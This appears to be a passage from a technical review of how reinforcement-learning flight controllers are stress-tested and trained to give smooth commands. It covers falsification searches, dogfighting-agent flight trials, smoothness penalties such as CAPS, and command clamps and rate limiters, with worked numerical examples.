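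Optimisation does not always find violations faster than random sampling. In tests on a simulated car, random sampling broke a limit on engine speed after 8 simulations on average, while ATheNA needed 179. But on a limit on road speed, which can only be broken with sustained high throttle, random sampling found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) excludes a benchmark as too easy if random search breaks it within 75 simulations in more than half of 50 attempts. Random search is also a sensible first step for an engineer because it needs no tuning.

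### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures, because an optimiser may otherwise find one that requires a gust no aircraft will ever meet. A second learner controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors or the reactions of other pilots, while the controller under test stays the same. At each step the learner's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the flight ends without a failure. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward is the most probable one that causes a failure.

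If gusts follow a normal distribution, the log-probability of a gust of x standard deviations is −x²/2, apart from a constant. One gust of 4 standard deviations contributes −8, and ten gusts of 1 standard deviation contribute −5 in total. If either sequence would overload the aircraft, the ten smaller gusts are e³, or about 20, times as likely. This measure suits lightly damped aircraft, where modest disturbances at the right frequency can build up a large load.

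*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure meant that two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contained complicated models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the learner did not set each disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the learner instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The search covered 100 encounters and found a near collision in 18 of them. The learner steered every encounter towards failure, so this result does not mean that 18% of real encounters would end that way.

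The same study tested ACAS X against its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters that only one of them handled badly. ACAS X advises pilots and does not move control surfaces, so these results don't apply to oscillating commands. But the same kind of comparison would be useful for a learned controller. If the network overloads the wing in gusts that a conventional controller handles safely, engineers know that the overload was avoidable.

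### Learning the worst manoeuvre

A reinforcement-learning search can also look for the worst possible manoeuvre, regardless of how likely it is. The learner chooses each input based on how the aircraft has responded, and is rewarded for lowering the robustness score. An input could be a new target heading, a movement of the pilot's stick or a turn by an opposing aircraft. This method should suit failures that depend on timing, because the learner can learn, for instance, that changing the target heading at the peak of each sideslip produces the largest load.

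Khandait and colleagues describe CRLFal, a tool of this type with an actor and a critic. It rewards the learner at each step according to how much the latest part of the run contributed to a violation, so the learner gets feedback before the run ends. In all ten trials, CRLFal found inputs that made the car exceed its road-speed limit, after 31 simulations on average, whereas random sampling had found none. The F-16 ground-collision task is a poor test of the approach because its only inputs are the starting angles, which leaves the learner nothing to control once the flight begins.

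Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of runs and failures for an aircraft. The closest practice is the training of dogfighting agents. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company pits its best agents against increasingly capable opponents in millions of simulated dogfights a day. Those opponents presumably learn to win rather than to make the agent overload its wing. Developers could train an opponent to cause overloads by rewarding it whenever the agent's load factor exceeds the aircraft's limit.

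### Test inputs in flight

A search can find only failures that the simulator is able to produce. In flight, engineers test the actual delays, actuators and structure, but they can afford far fewer attempts. They therefore rely on a few standard inputs:

- A control rap is a sharp tap on the stick or a brief kick to a control surface. It sets the structure vibrating, and the rate at which the vibration dies away gives the damping. If each peak is 88% as high as the one before, the damping ratio is −ln(0.88)/2π, or 0.02.
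- A doublet is a push in one direction followed by an equal push in the other. It excites the aircraft most strongly at a frequency of about 0.74 divided by its total duration. A one-second doublet therefore suits the slow motions of the whole aircraft, while a 5 Hz wing mode needs one of about 0.15 seconds.
- A frequency sweep is a sine wave whose frequency slowly rises. Comparing it with the response gives the gain and phase lag at each frequency.

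The sweep can warn of an oscillation before one occurs. If the gain around the control loop is 0.5 at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees, the gain can double before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers can measure the loop gain of a learned controller by adding the sine wave to the network's command while the network is still controlling the aircraft. Because a network's gain is not fixed, engineers learn little about a hard turn at high speed from a gentle sweep in level flight. They have to repeat the sweep at several amplitudes and speeds, and in several manoeuvres.

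Flight test teams begin with small inputs in mild conditions and continue only while the measurements agree with the predictions. Suppose a wing mode has a damping ratio of 0.04 at 200 knots and 0.03 at 250 knots. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 400 knots, but a careful team would stop well below that speed because damping can also fall suddenly. Mild flights are a less reliable guide to how a network will behave in harsher conditions.

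Ordinary flying can also expose situations that the simulator left out. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose learned controller steers it into a target. In the early flights, the team could not tell whether the controller or the target-tracking system was causing the misses. They then gave the controller a virtual target, which removed the tracking problem, and the aircraft reached it much as in simulation. Each training flight had ended at the target, but the real aircraft flew on through the virtual one, and in three of six attempts the network turned aggressively to bring it back into view. Any search in that simulator would have missed this turn, because every simulated flight stopped too soon. The earlier flights also differed from training because telemetry arrived only 10 to 20 times a second, while the network had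 trained with 40 to 50 updates a second.

### The dogfighting agents of 2022 and 2023

The best-known flights of AI agents took place on the X-62A under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Search describes how developers ran the agents first in pure simulation and then with the real aircraft hardware connected to a simulator, before flying them. In the air, the agents received the opponent's position and motion directly instead of detecting them with sensors.

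Four developers flew different agents in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA did not say whether the differences were in loads, timing, tactics or something else.

Later the agents fought against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in the programme. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to head-on engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent during the dogfights. This result is encouraging, but it does not cover the automatic safety trips or the programme's other flights.

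Shield AI, one of the four developers, gives the clearest public example of aggressive behaviour. Pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. The engineers added this constraint to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. Excessive closing speed is a different fault from a command that oscillates or overloads the wing. The company lists control smoothness and g-loading among its performance measures but gives no values for either.

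Shield AI's test rules called for stopping an engagement if the aircraft descended below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The aim was "near-zero" safety violations, but the company does not state how many occurred.

### Have Remy and the flights of 2026

In autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew agents trained to evade missiles against simulated ones. According to Aerospace America, at least five agents flew on half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin had trained its agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that the real aircraft would behave like some mixture of them. The best agents then moved to increasingly realistic simulators before flying.

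Most manoeuvres were what the crews expected, but in one case, to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose toward the aircraft's belly, and the resulting negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally avoid this. Heidlauf and colleagues explain that F-16 pilots prefer to descend by rolling upside down and pulling, because people tolerate positive g much better than negative g. The F-16 benchmark's load limits likewise allow much more positive g than negative g. Aerospace America doesn't report the load factor in that turn or whether the agent had done the same in the simulator.

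The crews took over when an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. Only the last would count as a safety intervention, and no separate count of it has been published. The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight. The Aviationist quotes Lockheed Martin's claim of "robust sim-to-real transfer" in over 100 test points. The company also tried algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. The algorithms' measurements would be the best evidence for the claim, but Lockheed Martin has not released them.

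In the 27 intercepts of April 2026, an infrared sensor in a pod tracked a live T-38 jet and supplied the jet's position to the agent (Lockheed Martin, 2026). This is a harder test for smooth commands than the dogfights, because the agent's inputs now contain sensor noise. Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not mention command smoothness, loads, interventions or differences from simulation in its announcement.

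*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that flights in June 2026 tested the converted VENOM aircraft and that an agent took control about a month later. DARPA adds that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Neither account gives the number of flights with an agent in control or describes how the agent behaved.

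None of these public accounts mentions raps, doublets or frequency sweeps with an agent in control. The teams may have made such measurements and kept them private. Deliberate attempts to break a safety system are on record for the X-62A, but a human pilot made them in the flights of Singletary and colleagues.

### From "no failure found" to "safe"

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of issuing an unsafe command on every flight. The chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5% and solve for p, we get

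p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n flights without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 21 flights, that limit is about 14%, or one flight in seven. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a team would need about three million flights without a failure.

The rule assumes the flights are independent. If none of the 27 intercepts contained an unsafe command, which Lockheed Martin has not stated, the limit would be 11% per intercept. But the intercepts took place on only eight flights, and those on the same flight shared an aircraft, the weather and possibly an agent. Treating each flight as one trial would give an exact limit of 31% per flight.

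The controller also has to stay the same for the rule of three to apply. During the 21 flights of the dogfight programme, the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. AFRL praises the X-62A because developers can update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. This is an excellent way to improve an agent, but strictly speaking, the count of flights starts again after each update. The earlier flights remain useful evidence if the change was small, although the rule of three cannot be used to calculate how useful they are.

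Simulation can provide enough flights. At the rate Shield AI describes, three million dogfights would take a few days at most. But the result would apply only to the simulator, and both DARPA and Shield AI found that real flights differed from simulation. The result would also be valid only if engineers drew the conditions at random from those expected in service. A guided search chooses unusual flights instead, so the rule of three does not apply to it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* acknowledges that when such a search finds nothing, there may be no failure or the search may have missed it.

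A method called Part-X divides the possible starting states into regions and estimates the share of states that lead to a failure. In ten trials of the F-16 benchmark's ground-collision task, each with a budget of 2,000 simulations, it found no crash, and its 95% upper limit for the failing share was zero. The four other sets of results for the same task contain a crash in every trial. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse the contradiction. The participants may have set up the model differently, but the organisers could not check this. An engineer who saw only the Part-X result would have had a statistical argument that the system was safe.

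Even a proof that covers every state in a chosen set can only show that a controller meets the written requirement. The negative-g turn in Have Remy may well have stayed within the benchmark's limit of −2 g, in which case a search for violations of that limit would have counted it as safe.

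## Training controllers to give smoother commands

When a test reveals an oscillation, developers can retrain the network before it flies again. They can change the reward, penalise rough commands directly, build a limit into the network or make the simulator behave more like the aircraft. Quadrotor flights provide the clearest measurements, while most results for aeroplanes come from simulation.

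### Penalties in the reward

The simplest change is to subtract points for large or rapidly changing commands. For pitch control, the reward at each step could be

r = −e² − c₁aₜ² − c₂(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

where e is the pitch error, aₜ the current command and aₜ₋₁ the previous one. The weight c₁ sets the price of control effort, and c₂ the price of changing the command.

Small changes in these weights can have large effects. Suppose the command is a pitch rate that the simulated aircraft carries out at once, and c₂ is zero. Over a long flight, the best controller then has a gain of

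k = 1/√c₁

With c₁ = 0.0001 the gain is 100 per second, and halving the gain requires quadrupling c₁. On the aircraft with a 0.1-second delay discussed earlier, the gain has to stay below 15.7 per second, so c₁ has to be above 0.004. If the simulator leaves out the delay, however, tracking only gets worse as c₁ rises, and the developer can't tell from the training results when to stop raising it.

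Penalty weights can also be too large. Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, report that excessive penalties on motion kept a simulated quadrotor from moving towards its target, because staying stable in place brought a higher reward.

An effort penalty also discourages steady commands that the aircraft needs, such as the thrust that holds a quadrotor up. A penalty on changes in the command avoids this, but it makes the reward depend on the previous command, so the critic cannot predict the reward correctly unless it receives that command as an input.

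The penalties in a reward can have very uneven weights. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient with Symmetric Data Augmentation* (Li and van Kampen, 2024) trains a network to control the bank angle and sideslip of a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Its reward penalises errors, roll and yaw rates, and deflections of the aileron and rudder. Each surface can move 57.3 degrees either way, which is one radian, so the formula presumably uses radians. If so, holding the aileron at full deflection is penalised no more than a bank error of about 0.01 degrees, while a roll rate of 10 degrees per second is penalised as much as a bank error of 0.2 degrees. The reward therefore penalises the aircraft's motion more than the deflections, but a rapid aileron oscillation would barely affect that motion.

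A reward penalty also affects the policy only through the critic's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to penalise the policy directly. They had worked with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller for quadrotors whose developers had heavily tuned its reward to get smooth motor commands. The commands still oscillated in real flight, sometimes enough to overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and only a handful of the trained networks were fit to fly.

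### Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness

The method that Mysore and colleagues proposed is Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). It leaves the reward alone and subtracts two penalties from the quantity that the policy's training maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

J is the usual objective, and the weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the penalties. The temporal penalty compares the commands for two successive states:

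L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

The spatial penalty compares the commands for a state and a randomly altered copy of it, s̄:

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

The copy comes from a normal distribution centred on sₜ whose width matches the expected sensor noise. Both penalties depend only on the network's outputs, so the training algorithm can calculate exactly how each parameter affects them without an estimate from the critic.

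Suppose a network commands 2.0 degrees of elevator and −1.0 degrees of aileron in one state, and 2.3 and −0.6 degrees in the next. The changes are 0.3 and 0.4 degrees, so

L_T = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

Now take the first state again, but alter the gyro reading by 0.1 degrees per second. If the network then commands 2.6 and −1.8 degrees, the differences are 0.6 and 0.8 degrees and

L_S = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0

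With λ_T = 0.1 and λ_S = 0.2, these pairs lower the objective by 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The spatial result is more worrying because a tiny sensor error moved the control surfaces twice as far as one time step of flight did.

The temporal penalty applies only to sequences of states that occur in the simulator. Mysore and colleagues added the spatial penalty to help the network handle the slightly different states that a real aircraft will produce.

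CAPS discourages reversals more than sudden jumps. Its temporal penalty uses the distance between consecutive commands, not the squared distance, so a single jump of 10 degrees gets the same penalty as ten steps of 1 degree in the same direction. Moving 10 degrees and back gets twice that penalty. With squared distances, the single jump would get ten times the penalty of the ten small steps.

The team first tried CAPS on a task simple enough that the best command is known. The network receives the difference between a value and its target, and its command is added to the value, so the ideal command equals the difference. Ordinary training produced networks whose commands switched between two extremes, and the value oscillated around the target. With CAPS, the commands plotted against the difference came close to the ideal straight line.

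Training for smoothness sometimes reduces performance. On a simulated pendulum, CAPS cut the smoothness score of TD3, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, from 0.044 to 0.006, where lower is smoother. But the average reward got worse, from −153 to −173, because the smoother networks took longer to reach the goal. On a simulated four-legged robot, the score fell only from 0.0091 to 0.0079, while the average reward rose from 3,088 to 3,872. The rewards of the 11 networks in each group varied so much that this rise may be due to chance.

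### The quadrotor flights

Mysore and colleagues then flew a quadrotor whose networks commanded the motors directly to follow the rotation rates a pilot requested. They used the same training algorithm and network structure as Neuroflight. For comparison, they also flew a conventional PID controller, Neuroflight's best network, and networks trained with only one of the two penalties. A PID controller adds terms proportional to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

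The table gives average errors in degrees per second, the average current, and the smoothness score multiplied by 1,000. The last three rows are averages over ten networks each.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Current in flight | Smoothness score in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.4 | 5.0 | 8.1 A | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight, best network | 7.3 | 5.2 | 22.9 A | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 11.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 A | 1.10 |
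| Spatial penalty only | 16.7 | 14.9 | 4.6 A | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 A | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, which is the source of the paper's claim of an almost 80% cut in power use. Neuroflight is an easy baseline to beat because it wasted so much power on oscillation. Compared with PID, CAPS drew 40% less current but had nearly twice the tracking error. The team considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight, but a more demanding task might require more accurate tracking.

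All ten CAPS networks were fit to fly, a clear improvement over Neuroflight. But the flights do not show how much of the improvement was due to CAPS, because the team also replaced Neuroflight's complicated reward with one for tracking error and a minimum thrust. The team had to add the thrust term because the simulator did not fully reproduce the drone's dynamics, and real flight needed a baseline thrust of about 30%. In simulation, the team compared networks with and without CAPS, using a reward for tracking error alone. Tracking was similar, and the CAPS networks' peak motor use stayed below 20%.

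The results also show why both penalties are useful. The temporal penalty alone gave better tracking than CAPS, but it made the commands about seven times as rough in flight. The spatial penalty alone pushed the motor commands into separate bands and gave the worst tracking of all. Networks trained with only the spatial penalty were as smooth in simulation as those trained with both, but more than twice as rough in flight, so a developer could not have chosen between them from the simulated smoothness scores.

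### Penalising size and setting the weight

A network that holds full thrust gets no penalty from CAPS, since its commands are the same from one step to the next and in neighbouring states. Yu and Lee noticed that their CAPS-trained networks occasionally commanded excessive thrust to correct position or heading quickly. They added a third penalty,

L_M = ‖π(sₜ) − ā‖

where ā is a normal command for the aircraft. When one network controls all four rotors, ā is a quarter of the quadrotor's weight for each rotor, or 5.3 newtons for their 2.15 kg machine. This penalty also narrows the range of commands that the network explores, which according to Yu and Lee speeds up learning.

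They tested their networks only in simulation and give no smoothness figures. They mainly compared a single network with a pair, one for position and one for heading. Starting 30 degrees off the desired heading, the better pair had an average position error of 5.9 centimetres in the more realistic of two simulators, compared with 34.3 centimetres for the single network. Starting 150 degrees off, the single network crashed. These results support dividing the task between two networks, but they do not show what the magnitude penalty contributed.

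A developer still has to choose the weight of each penalty. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* derives it from the maximum speed of the actuator, for a controller that keeps learning in flight. The controller predicts the aircraft's next state with a simple model that it updates continuously, and calculates the command û that its network would give there. The change from the current command u should satisfy

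g = ⅛‖u − û‖⁴ ≤ ε

After each step, the controller adjusts the weight λ of the smoothness penalty by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises after the network exceeds the threshold and falls again while it stays below it.

For example, an actuator that moves at most 60 degrees a second can cover 0.6 degrees between commands if the controller issues 100 a second. With changes measured in degrees, this makes ε = 0.0162. A predicted change of 1.2 degrees gives g = 0.259, and the weight rises by 0.243η. The weight then takes fifteen steps with a constant command to return to its earlier value. Large violations therefore have a lasting effect, but the method does not prevent the first one, because the weight rises only after the network has planned too large a change.

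Strong smoothing can also slow learning. The paper's proof that the network's parameters stay within bounds requires a limit on the learning rate that is inversely proportional to λ, so doubling λ halves the limit. This is a drawback for a controller meant to adapt quickly after damage. The proof assumes a constant λ, and the paper acknowledges that its limits are hard to check for the full controller.

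The method leaves out the spatial penalty of CAPS to save computation in flight. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the tests could not show how much this matters. Flying with a real gyro, which is noisy, would be a much harder test.

### Networks with a bounded gain

A designer can also limit how strongly a network responds to its inputs. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. The slope of common activation functions, such as tanh and ReLU, never exceeds one. A layer can therefore enlarge a difference between two inputs by no more than ‖W‖, the largest factor by which its matrix W stretches any vector. For the whole network, the Lipschitz constant satisfies

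L ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖Wₙ‖

If three layers have factors of 3, 4 and 2, the network's gain cannot exceed 24. Dividing each layer's matrix by 2 lowers this limit to 3. Developers can repeat the division after every training update, so the network learns within the limit from the start.

CAPS lowers the gain around the states used in training, whereas this ceiling holds for every input, including states that the simulator never produced. However, the ceiling is often far above the real gain, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. A network with a ceiling of 3 may have a true maximum of 1 and respond too weakly for good tracking. Calculating the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, since Mysore and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

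*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* mentions two less strict methods. One limits the gain only locally. The other penalises an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and its developers applied it to path-following vehicles. The paper rejects this approach for learning in flight, partly because the estimate takes extra computation.

A bounded network does not guarantee a stable control loop either, because each degree of deflection produces more force at higher airspeed. If the network moves the control surfaces directly, the designer has to set the bound for the highest airspeed or vary it with airspeed.

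### Policies that command increments

Another design makes the network output a change in the command instead of the command itself:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + Δ π(sₜ)

Here π(sₜ) lies between −1 and 1, and Δ is the largest step allowed. With Δ = 0.6 degrees and 50 commands a second, the commanded angle cannot change faster than 30 degrees a second, whatever the network has learned.

Limiting how fast a command can change reduces fast oscillations more than slow ones. A command that moves back and forth at a constant 30 degrees a second reaches 7.5 degrees either way at 1 Hz, but only 1.5 degrees at 5 Hz. On the hypothetical aircraft with a 5 Hz wing mode, the faster oscillation would eventually produce only about 30% of limit load.

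Adding up increments introduces a phase lag of 90 degrees. Suppose the command is a pitch rate and the network makes each increment proportional to the pitch error. The pitch angle already lags the pitch rate by 90 degrees, so the total lag is 180 degrees and the nose oscillates even without any delay. To damp the oscillation, the network also needs the current pitch rate or the previous command as an input. Training requires the previous command anyway, because the same increment has different effects at different deflections.

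A limiter placed after an ordinary network would impose the same maximum rate, but the network would not have trained with it. An incremental policy trains with the limit, so it learns to work within it, for instance by starting a turn earlier.

### Results for aeroplanes

Li and van Kampen report that researchers have adapted CAPS to the Flying-V, a design for a V-shaped airliner, and to the Cessna Citation. One of the Citation studies is Gavra and van Kampen's simulation, described earlier, in which a smoothness penalty made the TD3 network's commands much smoother. The table lists tracking and either smoothness or control effort for the aeroplane studies, and includes the quadrotor for comparison.

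| Aircraft and comparison | Evidence | Tracking | Smoothness or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CAPS against Neuroflight | Flown | Error 79% higher | Smoothness score 96% lower |
| Citation, evolved networks (SERL) against TD3 | Simulated | Lower reward in normal flight, but 45% lower error with limited ailerons | Score of −5 against −1500, where zero is smooth |
| Fixed-wing model, extra mirrored training data against none | Simulated | Bank error 80% lower | Aileron use 15% higher |
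| Angle-of-attack control, constrained increments against none | Simulated | Improved | Improved in general, but measures disagree for the inner loop |

The Citation result suggests that smoother commands need not worsen tracking when conditions differ from those in training. However, that result came from a different training method, not from a penalty alone.

Low control effort can be misleading, as the fixed-wing model shows. Li and van Kampen trained some networks with extra data, made by mirroring recorded flights from left to right. The networks trained without this data used the ailerons least, but only because they failed to follow half of the required manoeuvre.

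All of these networks were trained with both CAPS penalties, so the study does not show what effect the penalties had, though it was probably small. If both surfaces swung from one limit to the other, the two penalties would total about 0.00013. The reward subtracts 0.02, about 150 times as much, for holding both surfaces at full deflection for a single step. This ratio is the same whether the angles are in degrees or radians.

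### Delay, lag and filters in the simulator

Bøhn and colleagues found that including a delay in the training simulator was crucial for flying their fixed-wing drone. With the delay, excessive gains cause oscillations in the simulator as they do in flight, so they score badly. The network can also learn to compensate for the delay, provided it receives its own recent commands as input.

Take the pitch controller with a delay of 0.1 seconds. At 100 commands a second, ten commands are always on their way when the network calculates the next one. If it knows these ten commands, it can predict the pitch error that will remain after the aircraft has carried them out:

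predicted error = current error + sum of the ten commanded pitch rates × 0.01 seconds

A controller that responds to the predicted error can be stable at a gain of 50 per second, about three times the limit without the prediction.

Training with a simulated delay works only if that delay resembles the real one. With a gain of 50, the controller is still stable if the real delay is 0.12 seconds, but it oscillates if the delay is 0.2 seconds. Developers can vary the delay from one simulated flight to the next, so that the network learns either to respond more cautiously or to infer the delay from recent measurements. They still have to measure the delay on the real aircraft to know what range to use.

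Filters raise a similar problem. Mysore and colleagues took a network that was well trained for their simple task and added filters that suited a conventional controller. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the system responded without a filter, so it overcompensated when a filter changed the response.

Including the filter during training could remedy this, but a filter's output depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. If the network does not receive this history, the same state and command can lead to different results, and the team found that learning could fail completely. When the network received the history, training worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

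*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* avoids this difficulty in simulation by using two networks. The outer network commands a pitch rate, a low-pass filter removes rapid changes from that command, and the inner network moves the control surface to follow the filtered command. The inner network receives the filtered pitch-rate error directly, so neither network needs the filter's internal values as inputs. However, the inner network can still move the surface abruptly.

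Developers can also choose how often the network issues commands. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seemed to learn rougher behaviour when they could act much faster than the aircraft could respond. But issuing commands less often adds delay. Holding each command for 0.1 seconds, for example, adds 0.05 seconds on average, or 36 degrees of phase lag at 2 Hz.

Training with the actual delay, actuators and filters removes a mismatch between the simulator and the aircraft. This protects the structure only if the simulator also includes the structural modes and training penalizes the controller for exciting them.

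### Rare bursts, unfamiliar states and urgent corrections

A smoothness penalty lowers the average roughness of the commands but does not limit the worst case. On the aircraft with the 5 Hz wing mode, an elevator oscillation of 6 degrees either way reaches limit load in less than two seconds. The elevator travels a total of 240 degrees in two seconds of this oscillation. If this happens once in an hour of simulated flight, it adds only 0.07 degrees per second to the average, so training may still produce a controller that does it if tracking improves slightly. A larger penalty weight would make all commands smoother without ruling out the oscillation. Like the smoothness measures discussed earlier, the CAPS penalties also do not account for how close an oscillation is to a structural mode.

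The penalties offer even less assurance in states that training did not cover. Li and van Kampen trained their networks on target bank angles between 0 and 20 degrees, then tested them on following a smooth wave between −20 and 20 degrees. Without mirrored data, the networks failed on the negative half. The researchers divided a range of bank angles, sideslip angles and rotation rates into small cells, and training without mirroring covered only 0.29% of them. Mirroring raised this to 0.54%, which was enough for this test. Many of the other cells may be irrelevant in normal flight, but a gust or a fault could put the aircraft in one of them.

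A network can use symmetry to apply what it has learned to new situations without extra flights. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (Yu and Lee, 2025) builds symmetry into the network, so that a response learned at one heading applies at every other, and tests the approach on a real quadrotor. However, the network cannot use symmetry to work out how to respond to a higher airspeed, a jammed control surface or a new structural vibration.

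Too much smoothing is dangerous when the aircraft needs a rapid correction. The aircraft in the earlier example is descending 100 metres above its lowest permitted altitude, and needs about 60 metres to level out if its network commands 4 g at once. If the network instead raises the command from 1 g at 2 g per second, the aircraft needs about 95 metres and barely stays above the limit. At 1 g per second, it needs about 125 metres and drops below the limit. Developers should therefore include such emergencies in training and penalise a violation far more heavily than an abrupt command. Otherwise, the network may learn to give commands that are smooth enough for ordinary flight but change too slowly in an emergency.

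## Command limits and filters between the network and the control surfaces

Smoothness penalties do not rule out rough commands, so engineers can also apply a fixed rule to every command the network outputs, whatever the network has learned. Common methods are clamps, rate limits, filters and dead zones. None of them stops every bad command, and some delay good commands enough to start an oscillation.

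The earlier pitch controller with a 0.1-second delay makes these drawbacks easy to compare. It commands up to 12 degrees per second, and its gain has to stay below 15.7 per second. If training has produced a gain of 13, the control loop is stable without an added limit or filter, and an oscillation shrinks by 43% each cycle.

### Clamps

A clamp cuts off any command u that exceeds a fixed size M:

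y = max(−M, min(M, u))

Limiting the magnitude of each command to M prevents a single extreme command from driving a control surface to its stop, and it adds no phase lag. Any command smaller than M passes unchanged, so an oscillation within the limit gets through at every frequency. The limiters on the XQ-58A worked this way.

If the loop is already unstable, the clamp limits the size of the oscillation but does not stop it. At a gain of 20, halving the pitch controller's clamp to 6 degrees per second reduces the oscillation from 0.9 to 0.45 degrees in each direction. It also makes the aircraft less manoeuvrable, reducing the strongest steady pull at 150 metres per second from 4.2 g to 2.6 g.

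Clipping an oscillation also creates faster ones. Suppose a network commands the elevator to move 10 degrees either way at 1.67 Hz, and a clamp limits this to 5 degrees. The resulting flat-topped wave combines a 6.1-degree oscillation at 1.67 Hz, a 1.4-degree oscillation at 5 Hz and some smaller, faster ones. These partly cancel at the peaks, so the total stays within 5 degrees. On the invented aircraft with a wing mode at 5 Hz, the original command would produce 50% of limit load. The clipped command eventually produces about 60%, because its 5 Hz part excites the wing mode.

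A tight clamp is also risky on an unstable airframe. If each degree of excess angle of attack takes 2 degrees of elevator to counter, a controller with a 10-degree clamp cannot counter an excess above 5 degrees. Clamping causes another problem if the controller sums its errors over time. The sum keeps growing while the clamp limits the command, so the controller keeps commanding full deflection after the error has reversed. Engineers prevent this problem, called windup, by stopping the sum whenever the clamp is active.

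### Rate limits

A rate limiter's output follows the command, but no faster than a set rate. This stops sudden jumps and keeps large, fast commands from getting ahead of the actuator, but small, fast oscillations still pass. With a limit of 20 degrees per second, an elevator oscillation of 0.6 degrees at 5 Hz gets through unchanged and eventually produces 15% of limit load on the invented aircraft.

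The rate limiter adds lag when it is active. A command that oscillates between −10 and +10 degrees at 1 Hz has a peak rate of 2π × 1 × 10 = 62.8 degrees per second. If the limit is 20 degrees per second, the limiter's output always moves at that rate, like the saturated actuator described earlier. The output reverses only when it meets the returning command, which by then has dropped from 10 degrees to 5. The result is a triangular wave with an amplitude of 5 degrees that lags the command by a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees of phase.

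For a command of amplitude A and frequency f that keeps the limiter fully active, the output has amplitude R/(4f) and trails by

arccos(R / (4fA))

| Command at 1 Hz, either way | Output with a limit of 20 degrees per second | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 3 degrees | 0 degrees |
| 6 degrees | 5 degrees | 34 degrees |
| 10 degrees | 5 degrees | 60 degrees |
| 20 degrees | 5 degrees | 76 degrees |

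The lag depends on the size of the command, so tests with small inputs do not reveal it. If an engineer adds a limit of 40 degrees per second squared to the pitch controller with a gain of 13, the pitch-rate command takes 0.3 seconds to rise from zero to its full 12 degrees per second. Oscillations of up to about 0.9 degrees still die out. After a large turn of the nose, however, the aircraft overshoots by 2.1 degrees and then keeps swinging 2 degrees either way, once every 1.3 seconds, an oscillation that the controller would have damped without the limit.

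### Phase compensation and the Gripen

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter with an unstable airframe, had software rate limiters that kept its hydraulic actuators from reaching their maximum speed, but an active limiter added lag. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), the control system of such a fighter typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees, which is the extra lag it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The limiter's lag could use up much of this margin. Two Gripens crashed after pilot-induced oscillations, in 1989 and 1993.

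A phase-compensated rate limiter reverses its output when the command reverses, even if the output has not yet met the command. In the 1 Hz example, the output would still be a triangular wave of 5 degrees, but its peaks would coincide with those of the command. Some designs do this with logic that checks which way the command is moving, while Saab's engineers used feedback around the limiter.

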